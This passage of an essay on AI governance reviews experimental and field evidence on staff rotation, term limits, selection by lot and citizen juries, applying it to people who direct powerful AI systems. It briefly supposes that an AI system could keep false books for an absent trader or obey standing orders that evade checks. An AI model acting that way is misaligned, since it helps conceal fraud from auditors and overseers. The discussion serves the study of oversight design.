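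Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2021), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, removed the main source of distrust in Abbink's game. Their officials had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe, so a firm did not have to worry that an official would take its money and then decide honestly. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

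In Abbink's experiment, rotation reduced bribe offers but left refusals unchanged. The difference may arise because Abbink's officials could accept a bribe and still decide honestly, so they had little reason to refuse a large one. An official who has committed to repaying can avoid the corrupt decision only by refusing.

Oddly, firms kept offering bribes that officials rarely accepted. Fišar and colleagues found that this fits a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but make mistakes, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. In this model, the less money a mistake loses people, the more often they make it. If a refused offer costs a firm little, many firms will keep trying, and an honest official in a rotating post may get as many offers as before.

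Rotation may also add little where detection is already likely. In Indonesia, Nugroho, Winardi and colleagues (2023), in *An experiment on bribery, tenure duration, and punishment severity*, had 32 students play ten rounds of a similar game. Without audits, the average bribe was 2.63 units in fixed pairs and 1.65 in changing pairs, a significant difference. With a 25 percent chance of an audit that wiped out a briber's earnings, the average was 1.49 in fixed pairs and 1.85 in changing pairs, which was not a significant difference. The audits had already cut bribery in the fixed pairs, leaving less for rotation to prevent. With so few players, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Few governments can audit a quarter of all decisions.

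### How often to rotate, and whom

These games replace the official's partner after every round, but a real inspector might stay in a district for three years. A briber who needs a few months to win the inspector's trust would still have most of the term left to profit from it. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* reports another laboratory experiment, which varied the number of rounds between rotations and found no effect. The result is surprising if long relationships sustain bribery, but it is only one experiment, and a null result doesn't prove that the interval never matters.

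The evidence is better on which people need to be rotated. *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) studied bribery among three people instead of two. A firm reported its emissions and gained money by understating them. A verifier was supposed to confirm the report but could take a bribe to approve a false one. An official could then choose whether to check the report.

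*Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting* (Shen, Betz and Ortmann, 2014), an early version of this research, gives the payoffs. If a false report went unchecked, the official also shared in the bribe. If she checked an honest report, she lost half of her usual 36 points for the round. If she caught a false one, she collected a reward, and the firm and the verifier earned nothing for the rest of that part of the game. The game had three parts of six rounds each.

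The experimenters compared fixed groups of three with groups in which they rotated only the verifiers, only the officials, or both. Firms and verifiers became significantly more truthful only when both verifiers and officials rotated, and no form of rotation significantly changed what the officials did. Early results had suggested that rotating only the officials helped somewhat, but this finding does not appear in the published paper. The two versions that rotated a single role had 45 players each, compared with 54 in each of the others, so an effect was slightly harder to detect in them.

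Even full rotation did not end the false reports. Firms and verifiers could message each other, and on average they needed only two or three lines a round to reach an agreement. Shen, Betz and Ortmann also cite theoretical work by Kandori and Ellison on how cooperation can survive among people who keep changing partners. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone he meets, so distrust spreads until it reaches the person who started it. People who foresee this may keep their word even to strangers, including in a corrupt deal. The threat is more credible in a small group, where the distrust comes back sooner, and the players in this experiment changed partners within groups of nine.

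Moving the head of an agency every two years but leaving the permanent staff in place rotates only one of the officials a contractor might know. A contractor who has lost his friend at the top may still have one in the office below, who can vouch for him to the new head. Players in laboratory experiments can't rely on such introductions, because they don't know who their partners are or how those partners behaved before.

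### Corruption that needs no outside partner

In Abbink's game, an official who makes the corrupt decision without a bribe loses 6 talers. She has no reason to do it alone, so the game can only test whether rotation breaks up a deal between two people. If the corrupt decision instead paid her 50 talers and the honest one 36, she would gain 14 talers from corruption whichever firm she faced, and changing the firm every round would make no difference. A principal who used an AI system to enrich himself or to stay in power would be much closer to this second case. If Hadshar is right that AI systems could replace many of the people such a principal now needs, he would also have fewer human partners for rotation to separate him from.

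The players who rotated also stayed in their roles for the whole session. Rotation gave a dishonest official new firms to deal with but never replaced her, so these experiments can't measure how quickly people become corrupt in office or how often a handover replaces a bad official with a better one. In the simple model of terms, those two rates determined how much a short term helped.

None of the experiments rotated a whole team together. If a minister brings the same five advisers to each new post, the six keep whatever trust they have built up, and only their outside contacts change. Sharing a decision among colleagues may not help either. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and found more corruption when groups decided, among both bribe payers and bribe takers. The earlier figure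 for pairs of guards did not account for the influence that people who decide together have on each other.

The stakes were also small. A student in Bonn who took a bribe risked losing an evening's pay, and an official who returned a favour gave up 6 talers, or about nine euro cents. Abbink's design also left out the disadvantages of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of experience, which he said governments would have to weigh against any fall in corruption. Measuring these disadvantages requires data on banks, audit firms and public services that have rotated their staff.

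## Who seeks power, and what changes when leaders are drawn by lot

Selection by lot guards against the wrong people seeking power, and short terms guard against decent people getting worse once they hold it. It is rarely clear from real careers which danger is greater, because a minister who takes bribes may have been dishonest long before his appointment. Researchers have therefore studied the two separately, mostly with games played for small sums of money.

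### Do dishonest people want government jobs?

Hanna and Wang's *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017) found that Indian students who cheated in a simple game were more likely to want a government job. According to a 2014 draft of the paper, 669 students in Bangalore, all in their last year of college, each rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results, earning half a rupee per point. An honest student would score 147 points on average and reach 173 only about one time in a hundred, but 34 percent of the students reported at least 173.

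Students who reported more points than the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to prefer a government job. That gap is only marginally significant, but the evidence is stronger when the comparison uses each student's exact total. In another game, students who kept more money instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want a government job.

To check whether the dice game reflected behaviour at work, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had recorded the nurses' attendance in surprise visits over about two years. Nurses who reported more points than the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been at work.

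These results also matter for vetting candidates. The nurses' answers to direct questions, such as whether most businesses use bribes to win government contracts, did not predict absence. Their dice game scores did, but an employer who rejected every nurse scoring above the median would turn away half of them and cut absence by only about 3.5 percentage points. Candidates would presumably also stop cheating once they learned what the game was for.

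In Denmark, by contrast, *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that honest students were more likely to want public jobs. Barfort and colleagues ran an online survey of 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from one to six, saw a die roll on the screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. A correct guess earned 2 kroner, or about 33 US cents. If everyone had been honest, only 12 percent would have reported ten or more correct guesses, but 73 percent did.

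A student who cheats in a round always wins it, while an honest one wins one time in six. If Y is the number of wins a student reports, the researchers could therefore estimate how often he cheated as

6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

Someone who reported 20 wins, for example, probably cheated in about 40 percent of the rounds. That would give him 16 dishonest wins, plus four lucky ones from the other 24. By this measure, students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others.

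Pay seems to explain part of the difference. Students who cared a lot about wages cheated more and were less likely to want public jobs, and in Denmark these graduates start on about 5,000 kroner (833 dollars) a month more in the private sector. The students also chose between a public and a private job at various hypothetical wages. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who chose it cheated 12 percentage points more than those who chose the public job. At the usual gap of 5,000 kroner, the difference was 9 points. Once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, those who chose the public job cheated more.

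Most of this evidence concerns the jobs students said they wanted. Only 155 of them had graduated and found work by the end of 2017. Among them, the link between cheating and actual jobs was about as large as the link with stated preferences, but not statistically significant. Only 29 percent of invited students took part, although the results held up when the researchers adjusted for known differences between participants and nonparticipants.

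Leaders drawn by lot are, on average, only as good as the pool they come from, so selection by lot helps only where the people who seek office are worse than average. The Copenhagen students as a whole cheated 42 percent of the time, while those who wanted to be administrators cheated 36 percent of the time, so choosing administrators by lot would have been worse than choosing from that group. In Bangalore, selection by lot would probably have helped a little.

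Neither study was about people who want to run a large organisation, let alone control a powerful AI system. But the Danish answers about pay suggest that a post attracts more dishonest people as its rewards grow, and control of powerful AI could bring far more money and influence than any job in these surveys. The Indian pattern seems the safer assumption for such a post, though nobody has measured whether it holds there.

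Self-selection can also return after a draw if people are free to refuse. Suppose one person in ten would misuse an office, and all of those people would accept it but only 30 percent of the others would. Of every 100 people drawn, 10 who would misuse the office and 27 others would accept, so 10 of the 37 who serve, or 27 percent, would misuse it. Jury service avoids most of this problem by being compulsory, but it would be harder to force someone to run an AI company.

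### Does power make people worse?

Much of the psychological research on power has asked people to imagine having it, often with little or nothing at stake. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, instead gave some participants real power over other people's pay. According to Government Executive (2014), the participants came from a Swiss university, and in the first experiment chance decided who led and who followed. People who wanted power were therefore no more likely to get it, so differences in the leaders' behaviour could not come from who had sought the role.

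Each leader decided how much to pay himself and his followers. He could choose options that gave him more, but for every 5 units he gained, his followers together lost 6. The researchers varied his power by changing the number of followers and options he had. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders made more corrupt choices when they had more followers and when they had more options.

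Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a group thinks it acceptable for its leader to take an amount n. If he takes x, his satisfaction is

L + l·x − θ(p)·max(x − n, 0)

where L is what he starts with, l is what he gains from each extra unit, and θ(p) is the discomfort he feels for each unit above n. The model assumes that this discomfort falls as his power, p, grows. As long as the discomfort is greater than the gain, he stops at n. Once it is smaller, he takes as much as he can.

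Suppose each unit is worth 5 to him, and each unit too many causes him discomfort worth 7 when he has little power and 4 when he has a lot. He then behaves perfectly in the lesser post and as badly as possible in the greater one. Real people are unlikely to change so abruptly, but the example shows why a good record in a junior job, which most vetting relies on, may be a poor guide to conduct in a senior one.

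The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions, and the participants also said how a responsible leader should behave. The researchers measured leaders' honesty, using a personality test, and their testosterone. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power, as the researchers had expected it would. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

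In the simple model of terms of office, screening for honesty might therefore reduce the share of people who are corrupt when they arrive without doing much about the rate at which office corrupts the rest, though an experiment like this can't measure that yearly rate. The experiment also points to a problem with short terms. If power changes people almost as soon as they have it, replacing them more often does little good, because each new holder is affected in turn. The remedy would be to reduce the power itself, for example by limiting what one person may order an AI system to do without a colleague's agreement. Short terms help more against the slow drift that Federal Farmer described, which these experiments did not last long enough to test.

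### Leaders chosen at random

How leaders are chosen may also affect how they behave. *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, a 1998 paper by the psychologist S. Alexander Haslam and his colleagues, reports experiments on small groups doing a survival exercise. In such exercises, a group usually imagines that it is stranded and decides which supplies matter most. Groups with randomly selected leaders did better than groups whose leaders were chosen systematically. In a second experiment, they also did better than groups with no appointed leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision.

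Other people whom the researchers asked did not predict this. Members of the groups with random leaders thought their own groups less effective, too. The researchers suggest that a leader who has won a contest may assert superiority and so weaken the members' sense of belonging to one group.

However, Roberto (2011), in *How You Select the Leader Matters*, notes that the formal selection relied on group members' ratings of themselves. The winners were therefore the people who thought most highly of their own ability to lead, and nobody had checked whether they were right. The experiment is better evidence against letting people put themselves forward than against careful vetting by others. The random choice was not quite random either, because the researchers picked leaders by the alphabetical order of their last names, according to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*,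 a blog post by a university teacher. That would be a bad rule for a real office, because anyone could work out in advance whom to bribe, but it gave the leaders no reason to feel special.

A later experiment compared a contest, a lottery and a mixture of the two. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people. They argue that winning a contest confirms an overconfident person's belief that he is exceptional, whereas someone who knows that luck played a part is more likely to be humble. As *Are there measurable benefits in using a lottery to select leaders?* (2020) describes the design, each group got its leader in one of three ways:

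- The person with the highest score on a general knowledge test became leader.
- The experimenters drew the leader by lot from the three highest scorers.
- The experimenters drew the leader by lot from the whole group.

Berger and colleagues then used a measure from Bendahan and colleagues to assess how far leaders abused their power. Drawing the leader by lot from the top three scorers significantly reduced hubris. Overconfident leaders chosen this way abused their power less than overconfident leaders who had simply won the test.

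This mixture lowers quality only slightly when the best candidates are close. If the top three score 90, 88 and 86, a candidate drawn from among them scores on average two points below the best. The loss is much larger if one candidate is far ahead of the others. Berger and colleagues took the idea from the University of Basel, which adopted it by law in 1718 because powerful families had been deciding who became a professor. If two or three candidates were eligible, the university drew lots between them. If there were more, it divided the electors by lot into three groups, each group chose one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw picked the winner. A family that had bribed one group of electors would then have only a one-in-three chance of getting its candidate the post.

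The same method could choose the head of an AI oversight office from three good candidates, and it would probably reduce the value of campaigning for the job. It is less certain to keep the winner humble, because the leaders in the experiment had only just learned how they were chosen. Someone who has run a powerful organisation for three years, among people who praise him, may no longer think about the draw.

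### Should citizens drawn by lot make laws or check officials?

Some political theorists want to replace politicians with citizens drawn by lot. Bagg discusses several of these proposals in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. In one, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace an elected legislature with bodies of citizens drawn by lot, each handling a single issue. Guerrero argues that rich and powerful people can easily capture elected politicians, and would find it much harder to capture citizens whom nobody could have picked in advance.

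Bagg accepts much of this. He lists three ways in which powerful interests influence ordinary officials, and argues that a lot closes all of them:

1. They influence who gets the job, by funding a campaign or pressing whoever makes the appointment. Nobody can do this with a fair draw.
2. They influence an official's hopes for his career, for example by suggesting that a company might hire him later. Someone who serves for two weeks and then goes back to his old job has much less to hope for. An outsider could still offer cash or make threats, but the police can detect those more easily than a vague promise of work.
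3. They benefit from assumptions that people in politics share. Officials who went to similar schools and trust the same experts may all miss the same problem. Ordinary citizens are more varied and less attached to a party.

He borrows a general point from the political theorist Peter Stone. Any method that allows good reasons to influence a choice also allows bad ones to, and a lottery excludes both. A lottery makes sense when excluding the bad reasons matters more than keeping the good ones.

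Despite this, Bagg opposes legislatures drawn by lot. Laws draw on the same budget and affect one another, so a legislator needs years to learn enough to judge them independently. Citizens who served for years would form factions and start to think about political careers, and selection by lot would lose much of its advantage. Citizens who served for only months would depend on the staff who brief them and set the agenda, and lobbyists would try to capture the staff. Dividing the work among single-issue bodies, as Guerrero proposes, would not solve this, because someone would still have to decide which issues get a body and how to divide the budget among them.

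The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, whom Bagg cites, warn that randomly chosen legislators could over time come to trade favours as elected ones do, and that shorter terms would make them more dependent on how others frame the questions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont also doubts that selection by lot could solve the problems of today's democracies, and with the political theorist Nadia Urbinati she has argued that people drawn by lot answer to no one. Voters can, at least in principle, remove a bad politician, but they cannot vote out someone chosen by lot.

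The last-term effect therefore applies to people drawn by lot for a single term from the day they start. *Making Sortition Accountable*, a post on a blog that supports sortition, proposes an annual vote on whether to punish the people drawn by lot in that year or the previous four. If enough voters agreed, most of the serving members would lose their posts, and those punished would lose their pay and 70 percent of their wealth until an investigation cleared them. In the comments, other supporters of sortition object that this would punish innocent members along with guilty ones, and they would rather rely on courts or on review by a separate jury. One commenter suggests that no change to members' pay should take effect until everyone who proposed it has left, a simple rule that would stop members from raising their own pay without the need for punishment.

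Bagg proposes giving citizens a smaller task, on "citizen oversight juries" that would meet for a few days or weeks to decide whether a particular official decision had favoured a private interest at the public's expense. Service would be compulsory, which deals with the problem of people who refuse. Each side would present its case, as in a court, and the jury would answer yes or no by a standard fixed in advance. Some cases might come from appeals by outside groups, while others, such as defence contracts above a certain value, could go to a jury automatically. If the jury found enough evidence of capture, it might overturn the decision or send it to judges or legislators for further review.

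With this design, jurors don't need years of training. They get most of their information from opponents who each have a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so no neutral-looking adviser controls what they hear. The Athenian objection that nobody would pick a ship's pilot by lot is also much weaker here, since jurors don't run anything. They have little time to build a career or a faction, and there is little to steal in a single case.

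Whoever writes the rules for the juries could still write them to protect himself, though Bagg points out that any kind of oversight has this weakness. He worries most that juries would add one more body that can block a decision, which could make useful reforms harder. He argues for trying such juries but does not claim that anyone has shown that they reduce corruption.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

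Several people have proposed putting questions about AI to citizens drawn by lot. The technologist Aviv Ovadya has tried to persuade AI companies to let such groups set limits on what their systems do. He would pay the members, give them access to experts and to people with a stake in the outcome, and use neutral facilitators. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that a random sample of the public should help to decide which values AI governance should follow and who should make the rules. It notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies on public decisions by November 2021. But it gives few details about what an assembly on AI would do, and it had no active project on the subject at the time.

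Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, gives a more specific plan for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected people would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would choose three model constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its AI to follow. Developers could refuse to use them, but only models trained on one of the three could be sold to the federal government. Frazier expects that other customers would come to prefer the approved models as well.

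The council would choose among constitutions written by others. AI companies, research organisations and university programmes could submit them, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would check the submissions for gaps and risks and test how models trained on each one behaved. If AI systems changed enough to make a constitution inadequate, CAISI would recommend a review, and could call the council together and suggest amendments. A later council could keep, amend or replace what the previous one had chosen.

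Frazier's plan spares the council the hardest part of a legislator's job, drafting, by having it choose between finished documents. But the plan has several of the features that worried Bagg. A constitution covers almost everything a model does, so the question is very broad. Experts in government and industry would prepare the training materials, and AI companies would write many of the options. If every submission allowed a company's leaders to override the model's rules in secret, the first council could not choose one that didn't. CAISI's staff would also stay while the councils changed every two years, much as Athenian secretaries stayed while magistrates changed. It would help if people with opposing views briefed the council, as in Bagg's juries, and if members could ask for a clause to be added or removed.

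Even a perfect council of this kind would only partly protect against a corrupted principal. It could reject a constitution that told a model to obey one person without limit, but it would not see the principal's later orders. It would also have no power over a company that gave up federal contracts or trained a separate model for its leaders' own use.

Citizens can probably judge how much risk from AI is acceptable, and for whose benefit, as well as anyone can. But they are badly placed to work out why an AI system failed, which takes technical knowledge, speed and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, experts would have to act before an assembly could meet. One assembly could still decide beforehand what officials may do, and another could judge afterwards whether they had stayed within those limits.

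Bagg's juries could be useful for that second task. Suppose every order to remove a safeguard from an AI system, or to give one person sole control of it, went automatically to a jury drawn by lot. After hearing advocates for both sides, the jury would decide whether the order served the organisation's stated purpose or the person who gave it. A principal could not choose the jurors or know who they would be, so it would be hard to corrupt them before they met. But the jury would need complete records of what he had told the system to do, and the power to enforce its decision. The order would also have to wait for the verdict, because if the system obeyed at once, the principal might be able to ignore the jury by the time it ruled.

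## Rotation in banks, audit firms and public services

The laboratory games tested whether rotation breaks up deals between officials and the people who bribe them. Banks also rotate staff to expose problems that don't involve bribery. Whoever takes over a job sees what the last person left behind and has little reason to cover it up, so someone who knows that a successor is coming may admit to a problem before the successor finds it.

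### Loan officers who expect a successor

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found good evidence of this in the internal records of a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to several firms, and every month she rated how likely each was to repay, from 1 (safest) to 5. A poor rating reflected badly on her own earlier advice. The bank's policy was to reassign officers after about three years with a firm.

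A simplified version of the researchers' model, with made-up numbers, shows how this changes what she reports. Suppose half of the bank's officers are skilled. Loans made by skilled officers turn out well 80 percent of the time, and skilled officers notice 75 percent of the loans that go bad. For unskilled officers the figures are 20 and 25 percent. One officer has noticed a bad loan of her own, and all she cares about is how likely the bank thinks it is that she is skilled. If she reports the loan, the bank puts that chance at

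(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.43

If she says nothing and nobody else ever looks, the bank learns nothing and still puts her chance of being skilled at 50 percent, so she keeps quiet. If a successor is about to take over, he has an even chance of noticing the bad loan, and he will report it because he didn't make it and gets credit for spotting it. The bank then concludes that she made a bad loan and failed to notice it, and lowers its estimate to 8 percent. If he misses it too, the estimate rises to 62 percent. Silence now leaves her at 35 percent on average, so she does better to report the loan herself.

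The prospect of being replaced isn't always enough to make a loan officer report a bad loan. If skilled officers noticed only 60 percent of bad loans and unskilled ones 40 percent, she would still keep quiet.

The bank's records covered 1,248 firms and 100 officers. Near the end of an officer's second year with a firm, when a move was unlikely, her ratings were almost useless for predicting default. Firms she rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms she rated 1, once the researchers allowed for other banks' ratings of the same firms. Near the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points. The ratings improved even for firms whose officer stayed past the three years, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. Computer-generated ratings based on accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern.

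The officers had good reason to fear exposure. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year with it later managed about 15 percent fewer firms. The damage was two to four times as great if her successor revealed the bad news instead. In the 2010 version of their study, Hertzberg and colleagues add that the bank's lending decisions also came to depend more on officers' reports.

This mechanism relies on the outgoing person still having something to lose. All but one of these officers were still at the bank when the records ended. Rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of them, whose reputations were presumably settled. A principal who retired from controlling an AI system might not care what his successor found unless someone could still punish him, as the Athenians could punish officials after auditing them.

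### When the successor can't check

Rotation had a worse effect where the successor had little to check. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied more than 43,000 crop loans from 14 rural branches of an Indian bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The borrowers were small farmers who kept no accounts and filed no tax returns, and each loan was due in a single payment after 12 months. Officers judged the farmers largely by getting to know them. A successor couldn't tell whether the previous officer had done this properly, and when a loan from that officer's last year went bad, the bank couldn't tell which of the two was to blame.

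Defaults rose steadily among loans that officers made from about their 27th month onwards. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month. Loans that should have passed to a successor but didn't, because the officer stayed longer than expected, also did worse. That suggests the defaults came from officers choosing borrowers less carefully when they expected to be gone by the due date, rather than from the disruption of the handover.

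As their move approached, the same officers lent less often to farmers who had defaulted before. Their successors could see those defaults on the bank's books. So rotation improved the decisions that a successor could check and made the others worse.

A complete record of a principal's instructions to an AI system would put his successor in something like the position of the incoming loan officer at the Argentine bank. If the outgoing principal could give orders off the record, or have the system alter the record, a fixed end date might only make him more reckless in his last months. The successor must also want to find problems, and might not if the outgoing principal chose him.

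### Compulsory absence

Banks can get some of this benefit without moving anyone permanently. The US Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) after illegal activities had caused large trading losses. It told banks to keep staff in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because "most frauds or embezzlements require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". These staff are people who trade, transfer money, sign for the bank or have access to its books. Someone hiding a loss has to keep intercepting whatever would reveal it.

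The details are meant to stop the absent employee from working at a distance:

- Another employee must process the absent person's work every day, which is when anything odd should come to light.
- The absence must be long enough for all pending transactions to clear.
- The bank must cut off the absent person's remote access.
- Colleagues must not take instructions from the absent person and carry them out.
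- If managers make an exception, they must document it and tell the internal auditors.

The Federal Reserve reissued this advice in October 2025, removing only some references to reputational risk. The advice is based on supervisors' accumulated judgement, and they give no figures on how much fraud such absences uncover.

Similar absences would be easy to try with people who direct AI systems, but the case for them may be weaker there. A trader on holiday can't keep up a false set of books himself, but an AI system might do it for him. The ban on passing instructions through colleagues would also have to cover standing orders left with the system.

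### Rotating auditors

An outside auditor who checks the same company for many years may become too friendly with its managers or keep looking in the same places. The United States and the European Union therefore limit how long the same partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit, can stay in that role. The EU also limits how long a company can keep the same accounting firm.

| | Partner leading the audit | Accounting firm |
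|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years, then 5 years away | No limit |
| European Union | 7 years, then 3 years away | 10 years, then 4 years away |

EU countries can set shorter limits, or let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids and up to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The American limit dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Before the act, partners could stay for seven years and return after two.

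Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, examined 3,333 clients of six large US audit firms from 2008 to 2014, using confidential data from the American audit regulator. They found no sign that audits, on average, got worse over a partner's five years, and little sign that a new partner improved them. One exception was that companies announced corrections to their past accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner.

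This finding is hard to interpret because every partner in the study faced the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for standards to slip much, or that US auditors stay careful because of inspections and lawsuits. The limit is preventing a decline if the first explanation is right, but it may be unnecessary if the second is. To tell which is right, researchers would need to compare these partners with similar ones who had no limit.

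In a new partner's first year after a rotation, the audit took more hours and the client paid less for it, though fees rose and hours fell in later years. At large clients, a new partner often shadowed the old one before taking over. This probably prevented mistakes, but the newcomer learned the job from the person whose work he was supposed to look at afresh. A new principal briefed by the AI system that had served his predecessor would be in a similar position.

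Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined 6,103 annual reports from 2018 to 2022 for companies in 29 European countries. The study compared what auditors listed as key audit matters, the issues that had needed most of their attention. The lists changed considerably when a new firm took over the audit and only slightly when a new partner did. Federsel suggests that a new partner can't change much because firms standardise their methods and replace the members of an audit team gradually.

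A different list doesn't prove that the audit was better. In the American data, a new firm in its first year with a client was more likely to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls, but inspectors were also more likely to find fault with its audit. Other studies disagree about whether changing the firm or the partner improves audits. Federsel cites one from Italy in which audits improved only when the partner changed.

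A researcher using the American data could also go wrong by counting every change of partner as rotation. Some partners left before their five years were up, without an ordinary reason such as retirement or promotion. In the year before they left, their clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts, and inspectors were more likely to find faults. Accounting firms had apparently removed some partners because their audits were poor. If audits then improved, it would be wrong to credit rotation, because the firm had judged and replaced an individual, which is closer to vetting. Hertzberg and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because the Argentine bank often reassigned firms to a specialist after they had defaulted. They could measure the effect of rotation only because the three-year rule produced moves that depended on the calendar.

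### Customs officers and the market in postings

Customs services rotate their staff mainly to interrupt relationships with traders and smugglers, the mechanism that the laboratory games tested. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, reports that 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group in 2016 that they did this. A 2017 literature search that U4 cites found no field research on whether staff rotation works.

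The little evidence there is comes from tax receipts and opinions. In Moldova, the customs administration rotated 168 people in the second half of 2002. It reported that the Cahul office, where it had moved 80 percent of the staff, then collected more in one week than in the whole previous month. One unusually large shipment or a few weeks of fear could explain the increase. In Kenya, 70 percent of 107 people working in customs agreed that rotation had increased revenue, though some may have felt obliged to say so. A fall in reported cases would not show that rotation had reduced bribery either, because officers may only have become better at hiding it.

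U4 gives several examples of corrupt networks surviving rotation. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. In the Chinese city of Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation in one division failed because it had copied its bribery practices from other divisions, so newcomers may already have known how the system worked.

Rotation can also help middlemen. U4 describes a model by Bayar in which traders stop cultivating officers who will soon leave and pay a broker to do it. If it costs 100 to win an officer's trust and each trader would save 60 before the officer moves, no trader would do it alone. But a broker with ten such clients can pay the 100 once, charge each of them 20 and double his money. Bayar found that frequent enough rotation would discourage the broker too. In this example, if each trader could save only 5 before the officer left, ten of them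 would save 50 in total, which wouldn't cover the broker's costs.

Rotation also gives power to whoever decides the postings. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes there, partly to recover the money. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold criminal groups a secret rotation schedule showing which officers would work where. Some European border agencies used transfers to punish petty corruption, which gives dishonest officers a fresh start elsewhere. Managers could also use transfers to punish honest subordinates who refused to take part in corruption. Most Turkish police officers in one study thought their superiors applied the transfer policy unfairly, and one admitted to getting a false medical report to avoid a move he considered political. Romania repealed compulsory rotation for sensitive public posts in 2016, partly because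 people associated it with punishment under communism.

Fixing the date of every move would take away some of this power. Drawing the new postings by lot would take away more, because a manager couldn't sell a posting he didn't control. The draw would have to happen shortly before the move, or someone could sell the result.

Senior staff are sometimes exempt from rotation. Among EU border agencies, those in Poland and Bulgaria exempted high-ranking officers, while those in Estonia and Lithuania rotated only high-ranking officers. Exempting senior staff makes little sense if the worry is that an agency will be captured from the top, and the head of an AI company would be the equivalent of the most senior officer.

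### The cost of lost experience

Hamilton complained in 1788 that rotation removes officials just as they have gained experience. In El Salvador's customs service, managers rotated staff without making sure that everyone had the access needed to work, and goods were held up for long periods. Namibia's police seldom used their rotation policy because moving people cost so much, though officers thought rotation reduced corruption. Civil servants in Rome, however, told one researcher that rotation had helped their professional development.

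International organisations have the same problem with projects that last for years. Heinzel and Tobin, in *Managing Turnover*, found references to rotation or mobility policies in the public documents of 45 of the 54 main organisations working in development. The World Bank expects staff to stay in an assignment for at least three years and look for another by the fifth, and managers step in to move them after seven. Each of its projects has a leader who deals with the borrowing government, oversees spending and writes the progress reviews. Much of what that person knows about local politics and unfinished negotiations is never recorded in the files.

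Heinzel and Tobin cite studies that linked changes of project leader to weaker results at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. Their own earlier work linked unexpected departures at the World Bank to worse purchasing practices and more complaints to the panel that investigates its projects. These links don't show that departures caused all of these problems. A leader may leave because a project is already failing, just as American accounting firms moved partners whose audits had gone wrong.

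Departures under term limits and rotation are known in advance, so it matters whether planned departures do less harm than unexpected ones. Heinzel and Tobin expect that a scheduled move would do much less harm if the handover were good and the successor had worked in a similar country. They planned to test this by showing World Bank staff descriptions of invented projects, varying at random whether the leader left on schedule and how well the handover went. Random variation would keep the results from being skewed by leaders abandoning failing projects, but the answers would still be opinions about hypothetical cases.

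## Term limits in US state legislatures

American state legislatures have been the largest test of Hamilton's complaint about lost experience. Their term limits force out elected members but not the officials, staff and lobbyists who deal with them, so they also offer evidence on who gains when only some of the people around an institution have to leave.

The rules vary from state to state. North Dakota sets a lifetime limit of eight years in each of its two chambers. Nebraska, which has a single chamber, lets members serve two four-year terms in a row, after which they must wait four years before serving again. Ballotpedia's *Nebraska voters to decide on change to state legislative term limit* cites a count of only six senators who have returned since the limit took effect in 2006.

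Twenty-two states have enacted term limits, most of them in the 1990s and early 2000s, and 16 have them now, according to *Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026), a study for North Dakota's legislature. State supreme courts struck down the limits in Massachusetts, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming over how they were enacted, mostly because they required a constitutional amendment rather than an ordinary law. In Idaho and Utah, where the limits were also ordinary laws, the legislators repealed them.

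### What supporters promised

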